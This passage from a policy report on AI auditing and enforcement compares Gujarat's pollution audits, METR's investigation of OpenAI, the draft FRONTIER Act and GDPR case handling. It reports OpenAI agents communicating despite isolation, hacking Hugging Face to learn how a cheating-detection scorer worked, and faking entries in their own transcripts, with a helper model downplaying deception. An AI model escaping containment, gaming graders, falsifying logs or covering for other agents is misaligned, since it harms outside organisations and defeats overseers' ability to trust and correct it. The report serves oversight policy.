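Plants also polluted less once their auditors told the truth. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system than in the old one. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% cut in emissions. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of it. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell by almost half.

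The reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because truthful audits changed the behaviour of plants that expected a serious penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off electricity in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in less than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half.

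Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not say how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

The blogger gulzar05 (2017) objected that two layers of auditing would not work on a large scale because they demand too much of weak public bodies. Gujarat had already extended random assignment of auditors to the whole state in 2015, using software that lets neither plants nor officials choose the auditor. But J-PAL's description of the statewide scheme mentions only random assignment and a fixed price, not the repeat visits, which demand the most of public bodies.

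### What carries over to AI

An AI developer that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one, just as a Gujarati factory can. The practice of paying auditors from a central fund would also be easy to copy, since a levy on developers could supply the money.

Random assignment is harder in AI because it needs a large pool of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a handful of organisations can evaluate the most capable AI models. An AI auditor must also spend weeks learning a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need this kind of preparation, as in financial audit.

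Repeat checks also need to be adapted for AI. Auditors and engineers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants with the same equipment, whereas an AI model's score depends partly on the evaluator's token budget. The first auditor should therefore hand over the full test set-up and logs. With only five developers, repeating 20% of audits would mean checking one company a year, so repeating 20% of the tests in every audit would be better. These checks would catch a careless or dishonest auditor, but not a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

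### The audit market in 2026

METR is among the best-known evaluators of advanced models. It had a few dozen staff in 2025 and is funded by donations, including about $17 million pledged in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists. It does not charge developers for its assessments but accepts free use of their models. Irregular, which helped AISI measure hacking ability, raised $80 million from investors in 2025 and sells security testing to AI laboratories. Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models deceive people and has published research with OpenAI.

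Larger companies have a peripheral role in this market. CrowdStrike, a security company with about 10,000 employees, helped OpenAI check its account of how its agents hacked Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. CrowdStrike's extensive knowledge of break-ins does not necessarily extend to why a model decided to attempt one.

Firms that use AI have many more auditors to choose from than firms that develop it. The British government counted 524 companies selling AI assurance in 2024, of which 84 specialised in it. An insurer can therefore easily find a company to check its claims software for bias or review its handling of personal data, but few of these companies could test the underlying AI model.

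### METR's investigation of OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR to study the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, were to spend two days at OpenAI. After METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also received about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' unedited reasoning, up from about 285 at first.

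METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) established that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% were instances of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Many had received hacking tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, a check that OpenAI had not switched on. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

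The agents also learned to fake entries in their own transcripts. METR found faked commands in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small experiments. An auditor of AI agents therefore can't assume their logs are accurate. To test whether the data were complete, METR traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that wrote them. It concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages.

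The terms of the investigation left major questions unanswered. OpenAI limited it to seven agreed questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July. (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 to 13 July, the period METR mostly examined.) The agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but METR could not investigate that. The scope also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, why safeguards had failed and whether OpenAI's fixes would work. METR could not run experiments on the main model, because OpenAI had shut it down and barred its own researchers from using it too.

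Three people could not read all the evidence themselves. If each of the 1,300 transcripts held 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, reading them at 250 words a minute would take 130,000 hours, or about 65 years of full-time work. METR therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model overlooked a large amount of data in one analysis and played down an agent's deception in another. METR did not catch it lying but was not confident that it would have noticed. METR's analysis used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The $5.7 million that IFP allows for CAISSI's compute would pay for only 14 such investigations a year.

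OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, although METR had the right to describe the investigation's scope and terms. METR said that, apart from the redactions it had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR stood by its findings but admitted that the fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced how it drafted the report.

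Readers who commented on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, were much less forgiving. One argued that the work shouldn't be called independent when OpenAI could refuse access next time, and wanted AI investigators to have the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have. The objection to the terms is fair, though METR still published unflattering findings. METR has called for companies to record such incidents and, ideally, have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

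### Licensed verifiers

A licensing law would let auditors demand the access that METR had to negotiate. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill by US representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by CAISSI. The verifier would assess whether the developer followed its own safety framework and whether that framework was good enough. CAISSI could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or used obsolete methods, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

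Transformer pointed out that developers would not have to follow their verifier's advice. The draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for the most capable models, but thought the override would make it do more harm than good.

On 23 July 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the core of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The bill's text (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) requires large developers to have an outside auditor check each year whether they follow their own framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. "Very large" developers also need a licensed verifier,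 which must report at least every six months.

The verifier sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will respond, and the verifier has seven more days to judge whether the response is adequate. A developer that denies access or fails to respond can be fined up to $1 million a day, but the bill has no such fine for one that responds on time with an inadequate plan. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can consider an emergency order.

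| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | METR at OpenAI | FRONTIER Act verifier, July text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | The plant | Researchers, at random | OpenAI, by agreement with METR | The developer, from licensed verifiers |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | METR, with free model use from OpenAI | The developer |
| What can the auditor see? | The plant and its emissions | The plant and its emissions | Data that OpenAI agreed to supply | All records, staff and systems reasonably needed |
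| Who gets the report? | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | The public, after OpenAI's redactions | The government in full, the public with redactions |
| Who checks the auditor? | The regulator, rarely | Engineers, who repeat 20% of readings | Nobody with formal authority | The Commerce Department, which can order a repeat |

The bill has much stronger terms on access and reporting than METR's agreement, but it keeps the old Gujarat system's worst feature by letting developers choose and pay their verifiers. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI policy group Fathom, supports a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes", as quoted by Capitol Releases. In Gujarat, however, competition for clients led auditors to sell cheap reports based on little or no measurement. Verifiers could instead compete for licences, and the government could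 assign licensed verifiers to developers.

The bill also limits verifiers' accountability. Nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless the verifier's wilful misconduct had led to death or serious injury. Some protection is reasonable, because no small non-profit could insure itself against a catastrophe. But because verifiers would face little risk of being sued, they would need frequent repeat checks to keep them careful, which the bill allows but does not require. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Congress had passed neither version by early December.

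### Who audits the auditors

American financial auditors have had a similar conflict of interest for decades. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to license, inspect and fine auditors.

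Companies still choose and pay their auditors, although independent directors must now make the choice. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the SEC wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it. Only the partners in charge of an audit have to rotate, every five years.

The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least every three years. In 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024, it found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors pick many of the riskier audits, so the average audit is probably better. Still, after two decades of inspections, serious faults remained common in a profession with detailed standards and far more experience than AI auditors have.

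Some auditors have also tried to cheat their inspectors. KPMG hired staff from the board that inspects auditors and obtained secret lists of the audits it planned to review, then revised its paperwork for some of those audits. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI regulator should expect verifiers to try to recruit its testers, and should choose which tests to repeat only after the verifier has submitted its results and logs.

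This supervision is expensive. The board had a budget of about $400 million in 2025, 40 times CAISSI's annual appropriation. An AI regulator would have far fewer auditors to inspect, but it would still need staff who could redo the auditors' work. If each of eight developers needed six full-time assessors, a government that did all the work itself would need 48, at a cost of $16.8 million a year at IFP's rate of $350,000 a person. If private verifiers did the work and the government repeated a fifth of their tests, it would need about ten testers, at $3.5 million a year, plus staff to handle licensing and enforcement.

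Private auditing could therefore reduce the number of testers a regulator needs by almost 80%, if it can keep the remaining ten. Keeping them would become harder, because verifiers would compete with both laboratories and the government for the same experts. Higher pay might eventually attract more people to the field, but at first verifiers would mostly hire people who already test models elsewhere, perhaps including the regulator's own staff.

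The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that a government team might assess the most capable models faster and more independently than private auditors. A private market for this work would have to start almost from scratch, and there are only about five leading laboratories to cover. That argument is strong for model developers, as long as the government funds the team and lets it publish its findings. It is weaker for firms that merely use AI, because no central team could inspect thousands of them. For those firms, a regulator could rely mainly on private auditors and have its own engineers repeat a random sample of the auditors' tests.

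## Managing a caseload with too few staff: the GDPR record

An audit finding changes little until a regulator opens a case on it and sees it through. The longest record of understaffed regulators doing this against large technology firms comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. National data protection authorities enforce it and can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

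### From complaint to fine

People who think a company has misused their data can complain to the data protection authority in their own country, and an authority can also open a case itself. If the company operates in several countries, the authority where it has its main EU establishment leads the case. This "one-stop-shop" rule spares the company up to 30 investigations of the same conduct. But Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X all have their main EU establishment in Ireland, so many of the hardest cases go to the Irish Data Protection Commission.

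The lead authority investigates and lets the company respond to its provisional findings. It then sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the authorities sit, settles the dispute. The lead authority then issues the decision and any fine. In Ireland the company has 28 days to appeal, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland’s regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026), and it owes nothing until a court has confirmed the fine.

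Cases can wait at every stage. Most of these examples come from the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Stage | Case | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation and decision | TikTok's transfers of user data to China | 43 months, from September 2021 to April 2025 |
| Provisional findings | A user's request for data that Meta held | The user asked in 2018, the authority issued a preliminary draft in October 2025, and Meta challenged the draft in court that December |
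| Drafting | A ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory in Tullamore | 57 months between the final inquiry report and the draft decision |
| Appeal | WhatsApp's €225 million fine | Still undecided in February 2026, four and a half years after the fine |

The hospital case involved no foreign authority and no large technology company, so the one-stop-shop rule cannot explain the delay. An authority can have enough investigators but too few people to write decisions that will hold up on appeal.

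TikTok's case led to a second one because the company had given the authority wrong information. It had maintained that staff in China only viewed European data remotely, but in April 2025 it admitted that servers in China had stored some of the data. The authority fined TikTok €530 million over the remote access alone, and in July it opened a new inquiry into the storage.

The WhatsApp inquiry began in December 2018, according to The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026). The European Data Protection Board made the Irish authority raise its proposed fine, and a lower EU court then held that WhatsApp could not challenge the Board's decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union overturned that ruling in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026) and sent the case back, so seven years after the inquiry began, the EU courts had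 decided only that WhatsApp was allowed to sue.

### More complaints, written with AI

The Irish authority had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of €29.12 million. It received 16,160 new cases that year, 45% more than in 2024, but finished 11,734, up 12%. Many people had used AI to write their complaints, which made the files longer and more complicated. AI can therefore increase an overseer's workload even when the firms do nothing new.

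About a quarter of the staff deal directly with complaints, and the authority was on course to receive more than 20,000 in 2026, according to the Irish Examiner's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (2026). A quarter of the 295 staff is about 74 people, who finished an average of 159 cases each. Finishing 20,000 a year at that rate would take 126 people. The extra 52 would cost about €3.4 million a year at the authority's average pay and would only stop the backlog from growing.

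The 16,160 cases include requests for advice, and only 3,385 went on to formal complaint handling. Of the complaints, 42% concerned people's requests for copies of their own data. Most of these complaints grew out of another problem, such as a dispute with an employer or poor customer service. An authority that set its priorities by complaints would spend much of its time on such disputes and hear little about firms' internal AI agents.

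The authority also had 87 formal inquiries open. If the number of open cases stays steady, then

average time per case = open cases ÷ cases finished per year

The authority issued ten final decisions in 2025, which implies an average of almost nine years per inquiry. The true figure should be lower, because the authority also issued 92 provisional decisions, many of which should soon become final. By the same formula, an authority that finishes ten inquiries a year can have only about 12 open at once if it wants them to take 15 months on average.

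Other countries' authorities report similar strain. Between June 2022 and June 2023, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 70 of their representatives, from all 27 member states (Riehle 2024, *GDPR in Practice*). FRA's *Lack of resources undermine EU data protection enforcement* reports that most authorities struggled with large numbers of complaints, a growing workload, and too little money and staff. Authorities have an interest in saying this, since it supports their requests for bigger budgets, but the Irish figures are consistent with it.

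### Fines imposed and fines collected

European authorities imposed 2,161 fines worth €1.16 billion in 2025, according to the country figures in the EDPB's *Clarity in action* (2026), though its text gives a total of €1.15 billion. Slovakia imposed the most fines, 542, but they averaged only €865. Ireland's four fines had the highest total value of any country's. Together, Ireland and France imposed 88 fines, which made up 88% of the value of all fines.

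By April 2026, Ireland had collected about €20 million, or 0.5%, of the €4.04 billion in fines it had imposed under the GDPR, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Fines*. One fine on Meta accounts for €17 million of the amount collected. Companies have challenged all but two of the completed investigations into large technology firms, according to The Star's *WhatsApp wins court backing to challenge $268 million Irish privacy fine* (2026).

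The authority replies that Irish law forbids it to collect a fine during an appeal, and that it considers none of the fines uncollectable (The Irish Times, *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines*, 2026). This is a good defence of the authority, but the law still gives companies an incentive to delay payment. Meta has appealed against a €1.2 billion fine from 2023. At 3% interest, it earns €36 million from each year of delay, more than the authority's whole budget. A legislature could remove this incentive by charging interest or by requiring companies to pay before they sue, as the platforms did with their supervisory fees.

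### Why critics and authorities count differently

noyb, a campaign group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, files many of the complaints against large technology firms. In noyb's *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine* (2025), it divided the number of fines from 2018 to 2023 by all complaints and self-started investigations. The result ranged from 0.03% in the Netherlands to 6.84% in Slovakia, with Ireland at 0.26%.

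The choice of denominator largely determines such results. All four Irish fines of 2025 followed large-scale inquiries:

| Compared with | Number in 2025 | Four fines as a share |
|---|---|---|
| New cases, including requests for advice | 16,160 | 0.02% |
| Cases that went to formal complaint handling | 3,385 | 0.12% |
| Final decisions | 10 | 40% |
| Large-scale inquiries concluded | 4 | 100% |

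noyb's method counts a case that is still open as one without a fine, and it gives a fine that protects millions of users the same weight as a fine for one unanswered letter. National authorities also define a case differently, and the Board has started a project to align their statistics. Even so, noyb has a point about simple breaches. It notes that Spain received 15,128 complaints in 2022 and issued 378 fines, but issued 3.7 million speeding tickets. A speed camera proves most of its own case, which a privacy complaint does not, but an authority could handle ignored data requests in a nearly standard way.

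The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), another campaign group, examined only EU-level cases. Its report *5 years GDPR crisis* (2023) found that 64% of the 159 enforcement measures by late 2022 were merely reprimands, and that the Board had overruled Ireland in 75% of its decisions in such cases. That percentage comes from few cases, because the Board had issued only 11 binding decisions against any country by December 2023 (EDPB, 2023). But most of them were very large cases, so the pattern still matters.

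The Board said disputes were increasing because cases had become more numerous and more complex. It issued no binding decisions in 2025, for the second year running, and presents this as evidence of growing consensus. The lack of binding decisions could also mean that lead authorities are settling more of the cases that would once have caused a dispute. Ireland concluded 208 cross-border complaints in 2025, and 163 of them ended in an amicable resolution, in which the company usually gives the complainant what they asked for.

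Both campaign groups doubt that money is the main problem. Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech, says Irish association* reports that the authorities' combined budget doubled between 2016 and 2022, but this proves little because the GDPR also gave them much more to do. As noyb points out, the Dutch authority's budget rose by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines. This is better evidence that a larger budget does not by itself make an authority willing to impose fines.

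### Italy's case against OpenAI

The one-stop-shop rule also undid the first GDPR fine over generative AI. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without an establishment in the EU, so any national authority could act against it. On 20 March 2023, a fault let some users see the titles of others' conversations, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). Ten days later, the Italian authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order, and OpenAI made changes within about a month.

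The full investigation lasted until November 2024. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024), the Garante found that OpenAI had used personal data to train ChatGPT without first identifying a legal basis, and had not told users enough about it. The Garante also found that OpenAI had failed to report the March breach. It fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a public information campaign.

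By then OpenAI had an Irish establishment, opened in February 2024. The Garante referred any continuing violations to the Irish regulator but believed it could still punish the earlier ones. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled the whole decision a year later. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. Three years after the breach, Italy had no fine in force and no ruling on how OpenAI trained its model.

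A company can apparently take a case away from an authority by opening an office in another country, even after most of the work is done. The Garante could have reduced this risk by asking Ireland to run the rest of the investigation jointly as soon as OpenAI moved. The AI Act avoids the problem for general-purpose models, but it does so by adding every case to the small AI Office's queue.

### Deadlines without more staff

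The European Parliament and Council's *additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025) set time limits for cross-border cases. The rules apply from 2 April 2027 (Arthur Cox, 2025) and only to cases that begin after that date (Matheson, *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*), so they will not help with the existing backlog. CADE's *EU adopts new procedural rules to streamline cross-border GDPR enforcement* (2025) gives the limits for draft decisions.

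| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Reject an incomplete complaint | 2 weeks |
| Send a valid complaint to the lead authority | 6 weeks |
| Lead authority accepts the case or disputes that it should lead | 6 weeks |
| Lead authority sends the others a summary of the key issues | 3 months after accepting |
| Other authorities comment on the summary | 4 weeks, or 6 in a complex case |
| Lead authority submits a draft decision | 15 months, plus up to 12 in a complex case, or 12 months under a simplified procedure |

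If the 15 months start when the lead authority accepts the case, a complex complaint could take 30 months to reach a draft decision. The WhatsApp inquiry took 32 months to reach a fine, so the limits would mainly speed up cases slower than that one. The limits do not cover court appeals, which hold up nearly all of the uncollected money.

Some of the other changes may save more time than the deadlines. The early summary should reveal disagreements about a case's scope before the lead authority spends a year investigating the wrong question. Authorities may also limit the length of submissions, which should help with AI-written complaints and with companies that send thousands of pages.

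An authority that misses a deadline can still take the step later, and its decision remains valid. This is sensible, because otherwise a company could escape a fine by slowing the case down, but it means an authority loses little by being late. The main sanction is that other authorities can more easily take urgent measures of their own if the lead authority misses an extended deadline.

Austria's experience suggests that understaffed authorities will often miss the time limits. noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU* reports that the country's authority is supposed to decide cases within six months but often takes three years or more, even for an illegal cookie banner. Authorities could instead meet the deadline by investigating less. The new rules let them close a complaint about a person's data rights once the company has ended the violation, unless the complainant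 objects within four weeks. If an authority receives 20 cases a year and can fully investigate only ten, it has an obvious reason to close the other ten this way.

Forwarding complaints takes little skilled work and investigating them takes a lot, so the deadlines will probably speed up forwarding and make some investigations less thorough. Drug approvals just before the FDA's deadlines showed a similar pattern. A manager could detect this effect by comparing the share of cases that end in early resolution before April 2027 with the share after.

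### Choosing cases with fixed resources

One way to set priorities is to estimate how much harm each week of staff time would prevent:

priority = p × n × h ÷ w

Here p is the chance that action stops the harm, n the number of people affected, h the harm to each and w the staff-weeks needed. These cases are hypothetical:

| Case | p | n | h | w | Harm prevented per staff-week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
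| An insurer's AI agents reject valid claims | 0.5 | 20,000 | €500 | 100 | €50,000 |
| A global platform misuses data for advertising | 0.3 | 2,000,000 | €5 | 400 | €7,500 |
| An employer ignores one request for data | 0.9 | 1 | €200 | 0.5 | €360 |

The most famous company is not the best target here. But the formula leaves out deterrence, and a ruling against the platform might change how a whole industry behaves. It also assigns a number to rights that people may value for other reasons, so a manager should use it only as a starting point for discussion.

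The authority cannot drop the employer's case, because the GDPR requires it to handle every complaint "to the extent appropriate". In January 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the Austrian authority, holding that it may not refuse complaints as excessive merely because one person has filed many. An authority can still give a small complaint a standard letter and half a day's work.

| Method | What it saves | Sign that it is going wrong |
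|---|---|---|
| Prioritise by harm | Time spent on minor cases | The chosen targets are mostly firms too small to fight back |
| Settle | Drafting and years of appeals | The same company keeps settling the same complaint |
| Sample | Investigating every firm | The authority publishes its findings but opens no cases |
| Investigate jointly | Duplicated work and scarce experts | The partners spend longer agreeing on the scope than gathering evidence |

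Settlement works well when it ends the harm quickly. In September 2025, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that an unnamed company was selling the precise locations of people's phones. The Irish authority identified the company and persuaded it to suspend its use of Irish users' location data before the end of the year. The only fine Ireland collected in 2025 was €125,000 from Dublin's education authority, which accepted the findings against it over a data breach, received a lower fine and paid it within months.

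A discount can make sense for large fines too. If an authority has a 60% chance of keeping a €100 million fine after a five-year appeal, and discounts future money at 3% a year, the fine is worth about €52 million today. A settlement above that amount is worth more, but it gives up a precedent that could help in later cases. The Board's guidelines advise against amicable resolution for violations that are repeated or affect many people. The ICCL found that Ireland had resolved 83% of its cross-border complaints this way, even though 87% concerned large technology firms.

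Sampling lets a small authority examine a whole industry. In 2025, 32 authorities asked organisations how they handle requests to delete personal data, and 764 replied. The report described common faults and made non-binding recommendations. But questionnaires mostly show what organisations say they do, so an authority should also inspect a few at random and open cases against the worst.

Joint work itself takes staff time. The Irish authority received 1,015 requests for assistance from its European counterparts in 2025, about four per working day, and took part in more than 140 Board meetings. Sharing tools takes less time. The Board pays outside experts to build software that any authority can use, such as a free program for checking whether websites comply with the law. A joint investigation is worth the extra meetings mainly when one authority has the evidence or the engineers and another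 has the jurisdiction, as was the case with Italy and Ireland over OpenAI.

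## Acting in time against machine-speed conduct

A privacy case against a large company can take years, but AI agents can do serious damage within hours. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took control of several groups of Hugging Face's computers less than 13 hours after first running code on one of them. Almost five months later, the European Commission had not opened formal proceedings.

### The summer of 2026

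*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) pieces together events inside OpenAI from a talk the company gave on 5 August. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) gives the hours of the attack, based on Hugging Face's own analysis. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) is the main source for the EU's response.

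| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An OpenAI agent with an impossible task discovers that it can write files to a shared software server |
| 26 May | Agents use the server to reach the internet indirectly |
| 26 June | Agents take control of the server through a previously unknown flaw |
| 4 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI deletes their messages and fixes the flaw |
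| 8 July | Agents find a new way to communicate |
| 9 July, 02:28 UTC | First recorded action of the Hugging Face attack |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that the agents were its own |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models entered the systems of three outside organisations |
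| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |
| 14 October | Euronews reports that the AI Office has sent both companies requests about the incidents |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could open that month or in January |

The agents carried out more than 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. That is over 3,500 a day. No official could have reviewed them as they happened, and Hugging Face's own security team and software stopped the attack.

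Much of the delay occurred inside OpenAI. The agents had been looking for ways out for two months, and the outage on 4 July was a clear warning. OpenAI (2026) said its own security team had noticed the unusual activity. But according to Willison's timeline, the company connected the activity to Hugging Face only when it asked for some stolen credentials to be cancelled and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. A regulator that relied on OpenAI to report the attack would have heard nothing until a week after it ended.

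Anthropic's models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. By September, the company had disclosed a fourth such incident.

The Commission could not have used its new powers in July, and its first requests, in August, were general. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in the autumn the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their security and risk assessments. On 4 December, a spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the replies. By then, 144 days had passed since Hugging Face ended the attack, about 266 times the 13 hours the agents had needed.

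### Does the AI Act cover a failed test?

The Commission also has to show that the AI Act applies. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that some lawyers think this exemption means the Act doesn't cover testing. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release, so the exemption fits them well.

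It fits less well for the remaining agents, which were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. If Sol was already on the EU market during the attack, OpenAI could not describe the test as research before release. The Act also requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use, and that duty would mean little if it began only at release.

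The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and both companies' models ended up attacking real organisations. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape from a laboratory does not easily fit that definition.

Apollo Research, like Kwon and Casper, argues that the Act can cover a company's internal use of AI. That argument could apply to agents that do a developer's everyday work, but it does not apply to a model the developer is still testing.

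According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This approach seems more promising than treating the test as illegal, since both companies sell models in the EU and already have a duty to assess those models' risks. The argument is weakest for OpenAI's prototype, which is not one of those models. OpenAI could also object that the attack happened before the Commission had the power to fine anybody.

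No court has ruled on any of this, and a long dispute over jurisdiction could waste much of the investigation, as it did in Italy's case against OpenAI. The EU could avoid the problem in future cases by amending the Act so that the exemption ends as soon as a test affects a system outside the developer's control.

### Why the procedure takes time

A company facing a fine has a right to know the case against it and to reply. Under the European Commission's rules for cases against model providers, which took effect on 10 August, the Commission first sends the provider its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes, and the provider can ask for more time.

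The provider can also see the Commission's file, but only after receiving the findings. It gets every document the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed, while its outside lawyers and experts can see nearly all of the file. If the Commission wants to disclose a document that its owner considers secret, the owner has a week to object. The Commission can overrule the objection with a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week before disclosing it. A case with thousands of contested documents can therefore take a long time to prepare.

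Supporting documents that are not in an official EU language must come with a translation. OpenAI can submit its English records as they are, but DeepSeek would have to translate Chinese ones. A provider can ask the EU courts to annul the decision, and the courts can also change the amount of the fine.

The fixed waiting periods add up to weeks. Most of the remaining time goes into gathering evidence, preparing the file and writing a decision that can survive an appeal. An overseer could use AI to translate documents, find likely trade secrets and check citations, as long as a person reviewed the results. That would save time without taking anything away from the company.

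Cutting the company's rights can lose more time than it saves. In 2018 the Commission fined the chipmaker Qualcomm €997 million for paying Apple to use only its chips. The General Court annulled the fine in 2022, seven years after the Commission opened the investigation, partly because the Commission had not properly recorded its meetings with other companies and had changed its case without giving Qualcomm a full chance to respond.

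The reply also helps the overseer find its own mistakes. An investigator could mistake one of the OpenAI agents' faked commands for a real attack and wrongly accuse the company, and the company's engineers would be most likely to notice the mistake.

### Up to ten years to impose a fine

The Commission has five years to impose a fine on a model provider, starting on the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, on the day it stops. This limitation period restarts if the Commission requests information, asks to test the model, invites the provider to formal talks or opens proceedings. The total can't exceed ten years, not counting time the case spends before the EU courts. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it.

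If OpenAI's relevant conduct ended on 13 July 2026, the first deadline would be 13 July 2031. The request for information that autumn moved it to autumn 2031, and later steps could move it as far as July 2036.

On 12 October, the Commission published draft rules with similar limits for AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, such as a chatbot from the company that made its underlying model. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that six kinds of investigative step would restart the five-year period for imposing fines, again with a ten-year cap. The public could comment until 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year. The Digital Omnibus, which became law in July, had already let the office inspect the companies behind these systems and impose daily penalties on them.

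Long limitation periods stop a company from escaping a fine by stalling, which matters for an office with few investigators. But they don't speed up a case, and they may make it easier to delay. By 2036, OpenAI will have replaced the models involved many times, and most of the engineers who ran the test may have left. Within days of an incident, an overseer should therefore order the company to preserve its logs and a copy of the model, even if the investigation can't begin for months.

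### The crash of 6 May 2010

American financial regulators faced the same mismatch when computers took over share trading. At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, an investment firm started an automated programme to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, linked to the S&P 500 share index. The programme sold at a rate equal to 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and led the programme to sell faster.

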